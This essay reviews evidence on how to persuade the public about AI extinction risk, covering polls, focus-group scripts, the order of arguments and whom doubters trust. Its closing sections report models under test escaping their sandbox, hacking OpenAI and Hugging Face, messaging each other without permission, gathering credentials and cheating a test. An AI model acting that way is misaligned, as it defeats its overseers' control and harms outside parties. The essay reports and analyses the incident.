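The founder's account also conflicts with another source on a related point. According to the founder, the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The figures may come from different questions, but the conflict is a reason to be careful with the trial's numbers until someone has checked them against the lab's own.

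If the figures are right, the British and American results match on extinction but not on jobs, which came first in America and well behind environmental harms in Britain. This may be because the studies asked different questions, as well as because the countries differ. A worker who finds the jobs message compelling and plans to retrain would raise its score in the American study but not in the British one. The Americans also had no environmental messages to choose from, and the British index had no separate entry for harm to children.

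Other evidence partly supports the environmental result. The economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues ran an online experiment on AI's energy use and found that negative messages raised support for regulating AI. Outside experiments, the founder counts more than 800 American community groups fighting data centres, which they blame for high power bills, noise and water use. A data centre has an address and needs planning permission, so its neighbours know where to go and what to ask for, whereas someone campaigning against extinction would have to tell people both.

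### One victim or many

The way a campaigner tells a story can matter as much as the harm the story describes. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* summarises Tabi Ward's honours thesis on this subject. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics on the size of the problem. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks before and after each person read one story.

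All the stories raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it significantly more. Readers also found those versions more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference in concern. This explanation is less certain, because people who had just become worried about a story might call it vivid for that reason, and it is hard to determine from such an analysis whether the worry or the vividness came first.

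The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The other stories came from the news, but this one described something that hadn't happened. That counts somewhat against the view that only present harms feel real, and it is the most encouraging result here for someone who wants to talk about catastrophes. But the study measured concern, not action, and a nerve agent that kills one person is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, in which no individual victim stands out.

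The researchers' advice on existential risk goes beyond their data. They advise against the example of an AI asked to copy a strawberry "down to the cellular level", which Yudkowsky used to explain a technical problem. They prefer a picture much like Karnofsky's huge population of AI copies. That picture is probably easier to imagine, but they tested neither example, and neither involves a victim. One reader pointed out that the strawberry example was never meant to alarm anyone. Another warned that very specific examples seem to backfire and that people easily overgeneralise from such studies.

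A vivid story can mislead listeners even when it persuades them. Each detail about a named person on a particular day makes the story less likely to happen as told, yet the more persuasive the story is, the more likely listeners are to remember it as the advocate's prediction. The advocate can say it is only an illustration, but no one has tested how many listeners remember that.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

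Campaigners who want to mention both extinction and present harms may worry, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie do, that one distracts from the other. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments to test this. Some participants read headlines about existential threats, others about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets differed in content more than in style.

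The existential headlines mostly did not reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

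An advocate can therefore mention extinction without much fear that individual listeners will stop caring about jobs or bias. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie could reply that their complaint was about institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government has to divide limited staff and hours between dangers, a choice that survey respondents don't face when they rate two dangers on separate scales.

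Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article's main text gives no results for either. It also says little about how people who had read only about immediate harms rated existential ones. This comparison matters a great deal to campaigners because a rise in those ratings would mean that concern about immediate harms had carried over to existential ones, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi have made the data public, so anyone could check.

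### What would people ask for?

A campaign about AI's environmental damage could get everything it wants and still leave the risk of misaligned AI. In *Within Bounds*, a joint statement by the Green Screen Coalition and others, more than 100 organisations ask for AI systems to be compatible with "planetary boundaries", the ecological limits within which people can live safely. An AI that runs on solar power could still be misaligned. If neighbours block a data centre, the company may build it somewhere else, though enough local victories would slow the growth of computing power, which some advocates would welcome.

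Whether concern about immediate harms helps with catastrophic ones depends mainly on which measures people demand. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Demand | Concern that might prompt it | Likely effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or payments for displaced workers | Jobs | None |
| Age limits on companion chatbots | Children | Almost none |
| Clean power for data centres | Environment | None, unless it limits computing power |
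| Safety tests before release | Children, mental health | Useful if the tests cover dangerous abilities, but may miss systems that a company uses only internally |
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Several | Could help considerably |
| A way to shut AI down in a crisis | Several | Direct, if the system can't evade it |

Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the second half of the table. They argue that a scandal about chatbots and suicide could lead to testing, audits and legal liability, and that regulators could later use these powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into "the environment". They call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction, and they warn that a campaign could stop at age limits that calm the public without giving regulators any new powers. It could also lead the industry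 to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

Advocates may not need to start with chatbot harms to win support for policies that address loss of control. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Two of these, a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on AI chips, bear more directly on loss of control than anything a parent is likely to ask for after reading about chatbots. But this finding is about support, not action, and many people who agree to a kill switch in a survey will never mention it to a politician.

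### Can an engaged public learn about the larger danger?

The founder who reported the British trial answers the worry about demands by arguing that "an engaged public is a teachable one". In the founder's example, a parent who is worried about AI companions learns that nobody can make these systems reliably safe for children, then begins to wonder what that means for the same technology in other places. This is a good argument because the difficulty of making a chatbot behave is related to misalignment, so the parent has fewer unfamiliar steps to follow. It works less well for data centres, since learning about cooling water doesn't help someone understand why an AI might resist correction.

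The wider claim is that a narrow trigger can produce rules for the most advanced AI. The founder calls it unproven and "the claim most worth testing". The best example offered is the British campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a teenager whom Instagram had shown harmful material. Her father's campaign began with one platform and helped lead to the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. Public concern did widen, but every extension still protects people from what they see or do online, and none deals with an AI system that its developer can't control.

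California looks like a closer match. In the same 2025 session, its legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and another requiring the leading AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. But this timing doesn't mean that the first law helped the second, which followed a stronger bill on advanced AI that the governor had vetoed a year earlier.

Climate campaigners have done something similar on a larger scale. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with making a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. But burning less fuel reduces both the pollution and the warming, while few AI measures reduce both immediate harms and larger risks, and the measures people find most appealing may not be among them. Social Change Lab itself, in an essay that NationofChange republished as *Where is the AI safety movement?*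 (2025), described AI protests as "disparate and localized". It mentioned the campaigns that got cities to ban facial recognition but had not grown into a movement about AI's larger risks.

There is some evidence that people can learn, but none of it shows them learning in the way the founder describes. Margalit and Raviv changed people's opinions with facts, but on government use of AI. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares saw newcomers' estimates of the risk rise in a single evening, but those people had come to hear about extinction. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, when news of Adam Raine's death sent searches for "AI suicide" up sharply. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the smaller rise in extinction searches as a by-product of the rise in suicide searches. If they are right, this is weak evidence that people moved from one danger to the other, though it may only reflect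 newspapers mentioning both.

A proper test would recruit people through a campaign on a near-term harm, show a random half of them an argument about loss of control, and check months later what they believed and what they had signed. Some would certainly reject the argument. One reader of the founder's post called extinction risk "massively overblown" and said they would never join a movement devoted only to it, but would join one that dealt with the damage AI is visibly doing now. An advocate could get this reader to sign a petition for independent audits without changing their mind about extinction, but would probably have to change it to win their support for a halt to AI development.

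## Does the order of the arguments matter?

Research on other subjects suggests that the order of arguments usually matters less than which arguments a speaker includes. An advocate who wants support for both audits and a halt can talk about extinction and harm to children in the same speech. The obvious order is to start with children, whom people already worry about, and work up to extinction. In the summer of 2026 Engagious, an American firm that tests political and commercial messages, tried a script of this kind on focus groups and recommended it, but the firm didn't try any other order.

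### The Engagious script

Engagious held its first round of groups on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. They were dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so that researchers can see which sentences win them over and which lose them. The script recommended in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) has four parts:

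| Part | What the speaker covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy |
| 2. Emerging problems | A real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception |
| 3. Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI threatening people by itself |
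| 4. Rules | Government tests for risks, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, more local say over data centres |

The speaker was meant to earn credibility by talking about present harms, then use it to introduce catastrophic risks. This didn't work well in the first round. The case for catastrophic risk relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

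For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the incident in part two, a break-in at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before the first round (Gil, 2026, *Hugging Face*), but its full extent emerged only between the rounds. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering.

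The first-round results count slightly against the idea that the right opening makes the rest believable. Engagious had planned from the start to open with present harms, so the first-round script presumably did, but conservatives still found catastrophe implausible. The firm says it had not foreseen needing a real example.

Support for the six rules did not depend on fear of catastrophe in the first round, but it came with reservations. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

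An advocate who wants only support for these six rules may therefore not need the second and third parts of the script. Those parts matter more to an advocate who wants people to believe in the danger, or to support something stronger, such as a halt to AI development, which was not on the list.

### What the focus groups can't show

Engagious changed several things between the rounds. Besides replacing the executives with the incident, it added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. People who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. Removing the executives could have helped on its own, if conservatives had counted a weak argument against the whole script.

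The admission about science fiction may have helped more than it seems. According to *Persuasion*, a handbook chapter that reviews the research, speakers who mention an objection gain credibility even if they don't answer it, but they become more persuasive only if they answer it. Second-round participants brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*. Engagious thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point.

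The groups were also small. Engagious gives no number of participants, but *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to back Democrats* (Lopez, 2026) describes two groups that the firm helped run for another project, with 12 voters in total. If the AI groups were the same size, with one for each kind of participant, each round had about 24 people, only six of them conservative men. One talkative participant could change the mood of a group that small.

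Engagious published only its main findings, without scores, and did not name a client. On its *Swing Voter Project* page, the firm calls itself a "research and message refinement consultancy" and says it works for large companies and government leaders. It seems likely that Engagious had a client who favours AI regulation, because it called one script "pro-safety" and described the other, "techno-optimistic" script as the opposition. Participants didn't believe many of the opposition script's claims about health, food and the economy, and the AI industry would probably write a better one.

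Dial ratings also have a weakness, because a high rating during a speech may not last once the listener has thought about it. *UK Compass*, a British study of opinion on AI, used dial ratings to test five policy messages on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages that offered hope but named nobody responsible scored well while people listened, then "collapsed on reflection". The best messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy, which gives some support for ending with specific rules, as Engagious does.

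### Should the strongest argument come first or last?

In *Institutio Oratoria*, the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian passes on the advice that a prosecutor should open with a strong argument, put the weaker ones in the middle and save the strongest for the end. The defence should usually begin by answering the strongest argument against it, because the judge will otherwise keep thinking about it. A modern public-speaking textbook from W. W. Norton also recommends putting a weaker or less familiar point in the middle. Engagious put catastrophe in the third of four parts, which is consistent with this advice.

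There is much more advice about ordering arguments than evidence for it. LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Message* quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who thought that saving the strongest arguments for last might bring some benefit on average, but one "likely so small as to be negligible". The handbook chapter calls research on the question "surprisingly sparse". Nobody has found a large general advantage to putting the strongest arguments first or last, though this doesn't show that order never matters.

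Lawyers often say that 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements, before hearing any evidence. *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?* (2000), a law review article, traces the claim to a trial consultant's 1985 article, which put the figure at 80 to 90% and cited no published study. An expert on juries had also been unable to find the research behind the claim.

The same article distinguishes the effect of order on memory from its effect on persuasion, which people often confuse. People who memorise a list of numbers remember the first and last ones best, but people can change their minds without remembering what changed them. The points in an argument also differ in how striking they are. If a prosecutor mentions a knife dripping blood halfway through a list of facts about a killing, the jury will remember the knife. Listeners will probably also remember a claim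 that AI could kill everyone, wherever the speaker puts it.

### When two speakers disagree

Order has a clearer effect when two speakers argue against each other, although the findings conflict. An advantage for the first speaker is called a primacy effect, and an advantage for the last is called a recency effect. 1cademy's *Primacy vs. Recency Effect in Persuasion*, a study guide based on a psychology textbook, says that the first message tends to win when the second follows immediately, while a delay between them favours the second. Macmillan's *Getting Time on Your Side* adds that it is better to go first if the audience will take a break before deciding, and last if it will decide at once.

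| Timing | Who probably has the advantage |
|---|---|
| The speeches run back to back, and the audience decides after a break | The first speaker |
| A delay separates the speeches, and the audience decides right after the second | The last speaker |
| Both delays, or neither | Unclear, because the two rules conflict |

These are rules of thumb without effect sizes. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), a mathematical study of how opinions change, notes that it is not fully clear why the first speaker has the advantage in some experiments and the last speaker in others. The usual explanation for the first speaker's advantage is that the first speaker forms the listener's opinion, and the listener then resists the second speaker. But in the study's model of a biased listener, the last speaker usually wins.

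*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett and Griffiths, 2021) also found that people gave more weight to the evidence they saw second. In the experiment, two speakers each showed participants a piece of evidence about a set of sticks. One speaker wanted them to think the set was long, and the other wanted them to think it was short. The weak evidence effect occurs when weak evidence for a claim makes people believe it less, because they expect someone trying to persuade them to show the best evidence available. An advocate who opens with a poor argument may therefore make the audience more doubtful, even if the argument slightly supports the claim.

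The timing rules are useful for an advocate who has to debate a sceptic, but they don't help much with the Engagious script, in which one speaker makes the whole case and every part supports the same conclusion. There may also be no order that suits everyone. Shen's *Possible Mechanisms of Order Matching Effects in Attitude Persuasion* describes evidence that a message works better when it presents information in the order in which the listener formed the attitude. Someone who first came across the idea of dangerous AI in a film might then need a different speech from someone who first worried about it after losing work.

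### When a weak argument makes a strong one weaker

An advocate also has to decide whether to include a weaker argument in the speech at all. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested the effect of adding weaker arguments in four experiments with a total of 566 people. Participants read a made-up post or news article that supported a project. Some saw one strong argument, and others saw the same argument with three or four weaker ones. They then rated the project on a five-point scale.

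| Project | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments added | With moderate arguments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | Not tested | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway | 3.75 | 3.47 | Not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | Not tested |
| Having an annual health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

For the health check, the strong argument was that doctors could detect heart disease early. Adding arguments about diet tips and savings for the health system made people more favourable than the heart disease argument did alone. Adding arguments about a free video and a break from daily routine made them less favourable, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

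Obermaier and Koch meant the extra arguments about the cultural centre to be weak, but readers rated them slightly above the middle of the scale. The researchers formed their explanation after seeing the first two results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but they then tested both parts of it in the health-check experiment, and the results matched their predictions.

Suppose a listener rates three arguments about AI risk 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. If listeners add the ratings, the third argument helps, because it raises the total from 15 to 18. If they average them, it hurts, because it lowers the average from 7.5 to 6. Neither rule fits all the experiments. If people always added, a weak argument would never hurt, and if they always averaged, even the argument rated 7 would hurt, because it lowers the average from 8 to 7.5. The results suggest that the advocate should keep the argument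 rated 7 and drop the one rated 3.

A total or a plain average is the same in any order, so moving the weak argument wouldn't fix the problem. Order matters only if listeners give more weight to some positions than others. The table shows the averages if either the first or the last argument counts double:

| Arguments, in order | All count equally | First counts double | Last counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
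| 8, 7, 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| 3, 7, 8 | 6 | 5.25 | 6.5 |
| 7, 3, 8 | 6 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 8, 7 | 7.5 | 7.67 | 7.33 |

Quintilian's arrangement, which puts the weak argument in the middle, does fairly well whether the first or the last argument counts double, so it is a sensible choice for a speaker who doesn't know which to expect. But leaving out the weak argument works better than any order that includes it.

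The advocate has to use the listener's ratings, which may differ from the advocate's own. Obermaier and Koch suggest that a young smoker looking for a partner may care more about fresh breath than about lung cancer decades later. Nanotechnology might be an 8 to a reader of LessWrong and a 3 to leplen's colleagues in materials science. Musk's warnings may have been a 3 to the conservatives in the Engagious groups.

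In these experiments, though, Obermaier and Koch chose topics that participants had little reason to care about, and they think people who care more might find the same weak arguments fairly strong. They also always put the weak arguments first, which may have made the strong one look better by contrast, so the dilution might be worse in a speech that ends with its weak arguments.

The number of arguments may hardly matter for a listener who doesn't care about AI. Chaiken (1980) found that people with little stake in an issue changed their minds more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one. People with a larger stake were slightly more persuaded by the five arguments from the unlikable speaker.

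The advice to drop weak arguments also applies only to separate reasons for the same conclusion, and the standard case for AI risk is a chain of steps. If a listener gives the three steps probabilities of 80%, 70% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier steps hold, the conclusion's probability is about 17%. Leaving out the 30% step doesn't raise that figure, and an attentive listener will notice the gap, so the advocate needs a better argument for that step.

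### Three ways to begin

If a speaker opens with familiar harms, most listeners agree with something from the start. The speaker may seem more believable afterwards, although the first Engagious round suggests that this effect is limited. But most of these harms give little support to the conclusion. A listener who thinks other problems deserve attention first may even decide that jobs are one of those problems.

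In August 2026 a commenter in the forum thread *lc's shortform* argued for explaining existential risk first. The commenter thought an AI incident leads to useful rules only if people already understand the larger danger, and that otherwise "we'll regulate cyber rather than loss of control". This is a reason to explain loss of control before the next incident. The order matters less within a single speech, because someone who hears about a computer break-in and then about loss of control five minutes later can still connect them.

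Opening with extinction puts the main claim where even an impatient listener will hear it. It also lets the speaker immediately address the objection that AI causing extinction is science fiction, much as Quintilian advised the defence to do. But it warns listeners at once that the speaker wants to change their minds. According to the handbook chapter, people who get such a warning resist the message more than people who don't, though they still end up closer to the speaker's view than people who never hear it.

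The extinction message came last in the survey reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, but the survey compared single messages, so we can't tell whether it would do better after a message about jobs. Opening with superintelligence may still persuade people. In Wilson's pilot study, 52% of people who read a three-minute explanation of it said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, though he didn't test another order either.

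Ricón advises establishing a modest claim before a stronger one. An advocate following this advice would begin with his example of an AI with only ordinary tools, then discuss a more capable one. This differs from starting with jobs because the modest claim directly supports the stronger one. A listener who rejects the stronger claim can still accept the modest one, whereas someone who hears the strongest version first may reject everything. But some listeners will accept the modest claim and stop there.

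Two well-known sales techniques look similar to these openings. In the foot-in-the-door technique, a salesperson makes a small request before a large one, just as Ricón puts small claims before large ones. In the door-in-the-face technique, the salesperson starts with a request that people will refuse, then makes a smaller one. LibreTexts describes a study in which students asked people to spend two hours a week for two years as unpaid counsellors at a juvenile detention centre. Most refused. The students then asked them to take young offenders on a single two-hour trip to the zoo, and they were far more likely to agree than people who had heard only that request.

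Both techniques concern what people agree to do, so they are poor guides to what people will believe. The second probably works because the person asking seems to make a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. A campaigner who asks for a halt to AI development and then settles for audits has made a concession. A speaker who predicts extinction and then talks about lost jobs hasn't conceded anything. (Some people object that leading listeners to a conclusion gradually is manipulative, which is a separate question from whether it works.)

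### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could test the three openings with the same material. They would write one passage on familiar harms, one making Ricón's modest claim and one on extinction, and finish every version with the same proposed rules. Each participant would read the passages in one of these randomly assigned orders:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar harms | Modest claim | Extinction |
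| B | Modest claim | Extinction | Familiar harms |
| C | Extinction | Familiar harms | Modest claim |

Across groups, every passage appears once in each position, so a difference between the groups could not come from one having better material. Using several versions of each passage would keep the result from depending on one well-written paragraph. A fourth group would read everything except the familiar harms, to test whether including those harms strengthens or weakens the other arguments, and a fifth would read about something unrelated.

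The researchers should identify doubters in a separate survey at least a week earlier, so that participants don't feel they have to defend an answer they have just given. They should also let participants stop reading at any time, and the results should include those who do. Otherwise an opening that makes half the doubters quit could look very effective, because only the more receptive half would answer the final questions.

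Afterwards, participants would estimate the risk, say whether they support audits and a halt, and get the chance to sign a real petition. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later, since the order that works best on the day may not have the most lasting effect.

If O'Keefe is right, any effect of order will be small, so the trial has to be large. The researchers would need about 1,570 doubters in each of the five groups, or 7,850 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. If a quarter of American adults are doubters, the researchers would have to screen about 31,000 people with a short survey. The main experiment would still have fewer participants than Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

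The early survey should also record why each person doubts the risk, because the best opening may depend on the reason. Someone who thinks AI could never become capable enough might respond best to the modest claim. Someone who ranks extinction below other problems might read furthest if the text opens with jobs, but might also finish it more convinced that jobs should take priority over extinction.

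## Whom do doubters believe, and how much do real incidents help?

A trial of argument order would give everyone an anonymous text, but listeners normally know who is speaking, and they rely on that most when they can't check a claim themselves. They can work out on their own that an AI without hands could pay somebody to plug in an ice machine, but hardly any of them can check how an unreleased model behaved inside OpenAI, so they have to decide whether to trust the person describing it.

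In the online experiment on AI's energy use, it made little difference whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. But neither speaker had anything to sell, unlike company executives, whose warnings of catastrophe failed with conservatives in the first Engagious groups. The argument from expert opinion, which also depends on people taking somebody's word, came last in the AI Impacts poll.

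### Messages about scientific agreement

Climate campaigners often tell people how many scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. They expect this to make people more convinced themselves and then more likely to support action, a theory known as the gateway belief model. The effect seems to shrink at each step. In a test on about 10,500 people in 27 countries, such a message shifted estimates of scientific agreement by nearly half a standard deviation, but shifted beliefs about climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less. It did not directly raise support for public action.

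*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, applies the theory to AI in two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific agreement raised support for AI research indirectly. They led people to think that scientists agreed, and this belief made people more favourable and more hopeful. Hope played a larger part when people thought scientists could work together effectively.

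These experiments concern enthusiasm for beneficial AI, not catastrophic risk. That enthusiasm is nearly the opposite of what an advocate wants to produce, and a warning about extinction can't rely on hope in the same way, because part of the warning is that AI developers are failing to work together.

*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a climate experiment with 2,545 people, proposes that telling people scientists agree may also change what they think of the scientists. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, though with less of a political divide. Opinion about the risks of AI is now clearly divided by party. 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call them very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns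 are rising quickly* (2026).

### What AI researchers worry about

An appeal to consensus also requires that researchers agree. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Hype about AI, at 5.1%, was also a more common answer than existential risk.

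The 3.4% leaves out some related answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, and adding everyone who mentioned advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%. The question also asked for the biggest worry, not a probability, so a researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely might still name misinformation because they have already seen it. Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", therefore claims too much.

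AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so a sceptic can easily rebut an advocate who says they agree. Their disagreement is about a forecast, whereas climate scientists agree about the cause of a warming they have already measured. An advocate can more safely say that some researchers take the risk very seriously, and then explain why.

### The suspicion of hype

Many doubters suspect that company leaders talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains that if AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, which is a useful claim for those companies to make to investors. Some also suspect these leaders of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

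This is partly right, but the warnings also have drawbacks. Axios points out that they frighten consumers, and cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. They may also lead people to demand restrictions. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

In the same poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and 26% called the warnings marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The marketing explanation is probably more common among people who doubt the risk. Leaders who believe their own warnings can still be wrong, or be glad of the publicity.

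### People who gave something up

When doubters dismiss warnings about AI risk as marketing, the obvious reply is to cite people who lost money by speaking out. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

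Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still has shares in OpenAI. Those could bias him either way, since alarm about AI could make OpenAI look more valuable or bring regulation that lowers its value.

A warning is good evidence of danger when the speaker would be much less likely to give it if there were no danger. The table uses invented numbers for a listener who starts out thinking a catastrophe is 5% likely.

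| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains from sounding alarmed | 80% | 60% | 6.6% |
| A particular researcher who loses money by quitting | 10% | 2% | 21% |
| At least one of 500 such researchers | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5% |

The bottom row shows a sceptic's best reply to Coxon's example. In a large enough company, somebody will quit in alarm even if nothing is wrong, and journalists will find that person. On these numbers, about 10 of the 500 would quit if nothing were wrong, compared with about 50 if the danger were real. An advocate should therefore say how many people have left and how many with the same information have stayed.

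Senior scientists still at Anthropic and OpenAI backed Coxon's warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Their support makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent. But Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, so a sceptic could suspect the scientists of marketing. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire treated Coxon's own warning as a pitch for government regulation.

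Giving up shares shows that Coxon was sincere, not that he was right. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. His inside knowledge is most useful on narrower points, such as what his colleagues believe and how the models behave. For example, he said that models now detect when someone is testing them. His view on whether AI will kill everyone is a forecast, like anybody else's.

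### Did the resignation change anyone's mind?

Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but a view only means that the post appeared on a screen. News of earlier departures, including those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024, had spread much less. Fortune (2026) links the difference to public anger about data centres, which was almost absent in 2024 but had become a majority view by the time Coxon resigned. That is plausible, though much else had happened in AI by then.

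The polls don't show whether he changed people's opinions. Android Central reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described one from summer 2026. Neither poll used the same question as *Politico*.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | "Somewhat or very likely" that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
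| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| *Politico*, September 2026, after the resignation | At least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |

Measured belief in the danger halved and then more than doubled within a year, but most of that change surely comes from the wording. If we count only people who called the risk "significant" or "almost certain" in September, the last figure falls to 37%.

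Concern probably rose that month. YouGov described American worries as "rising quickly", and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings. But nobody can separate Coxon's effect from that of other news. YouGov also found conservatives no more worried in 2026 than in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that warnings reach everyone. To measure the effect of the next resignation, a pollster would need to start asking the same question every week before it happens.

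Whether people pay attention to AI risk may matter more than whether they believe in it. In the poll Jain described, a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The biggest news before the resignation was the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI had not meant to release did most of this.

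The models were mainly trying to cheat on the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many copies of the models working on separate tasks began messaging each other, which OpenAI had not allowed, and looking for answers on other companies' computers. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed the test required more, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

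Some copies refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead after another copy wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. One OpenAI team had seen early signs of trouble in late May. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found the attack reached a limited set of internal data and several service credentials, but had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the break-in was "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" from a language model in hacking.

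For a doubter who distrusts AI companies, it helps that the story doesn't depend only on OpenAI's account. The victim reported the attack first, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation.

### What the incident shows about misaligned AI

OpenAI did not intend its models to cheat, so the incident is a real example of misalignment and a good answer to someone who thinks a program only does what its programmers tell it to. Some copies also stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This resembles the worry in the standard case that AIs will seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

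But the models were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they sought power for its own sake or had plans beyond the test. OpenAI's staff also stopped the test runs and locked the main model away once they understood what was happening. The incident therefore gives strong support to the claim that AI is becoming capable, some support to the claim that it may be misaligned, and very little to the claim that it would defeat humanity.

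OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its existing monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if anyone had turned it on for these tests. A doubter can reasonably find this reassuring, but an advocate can reply that one of the world's leading AI companies didn't use the monitoring it already had.

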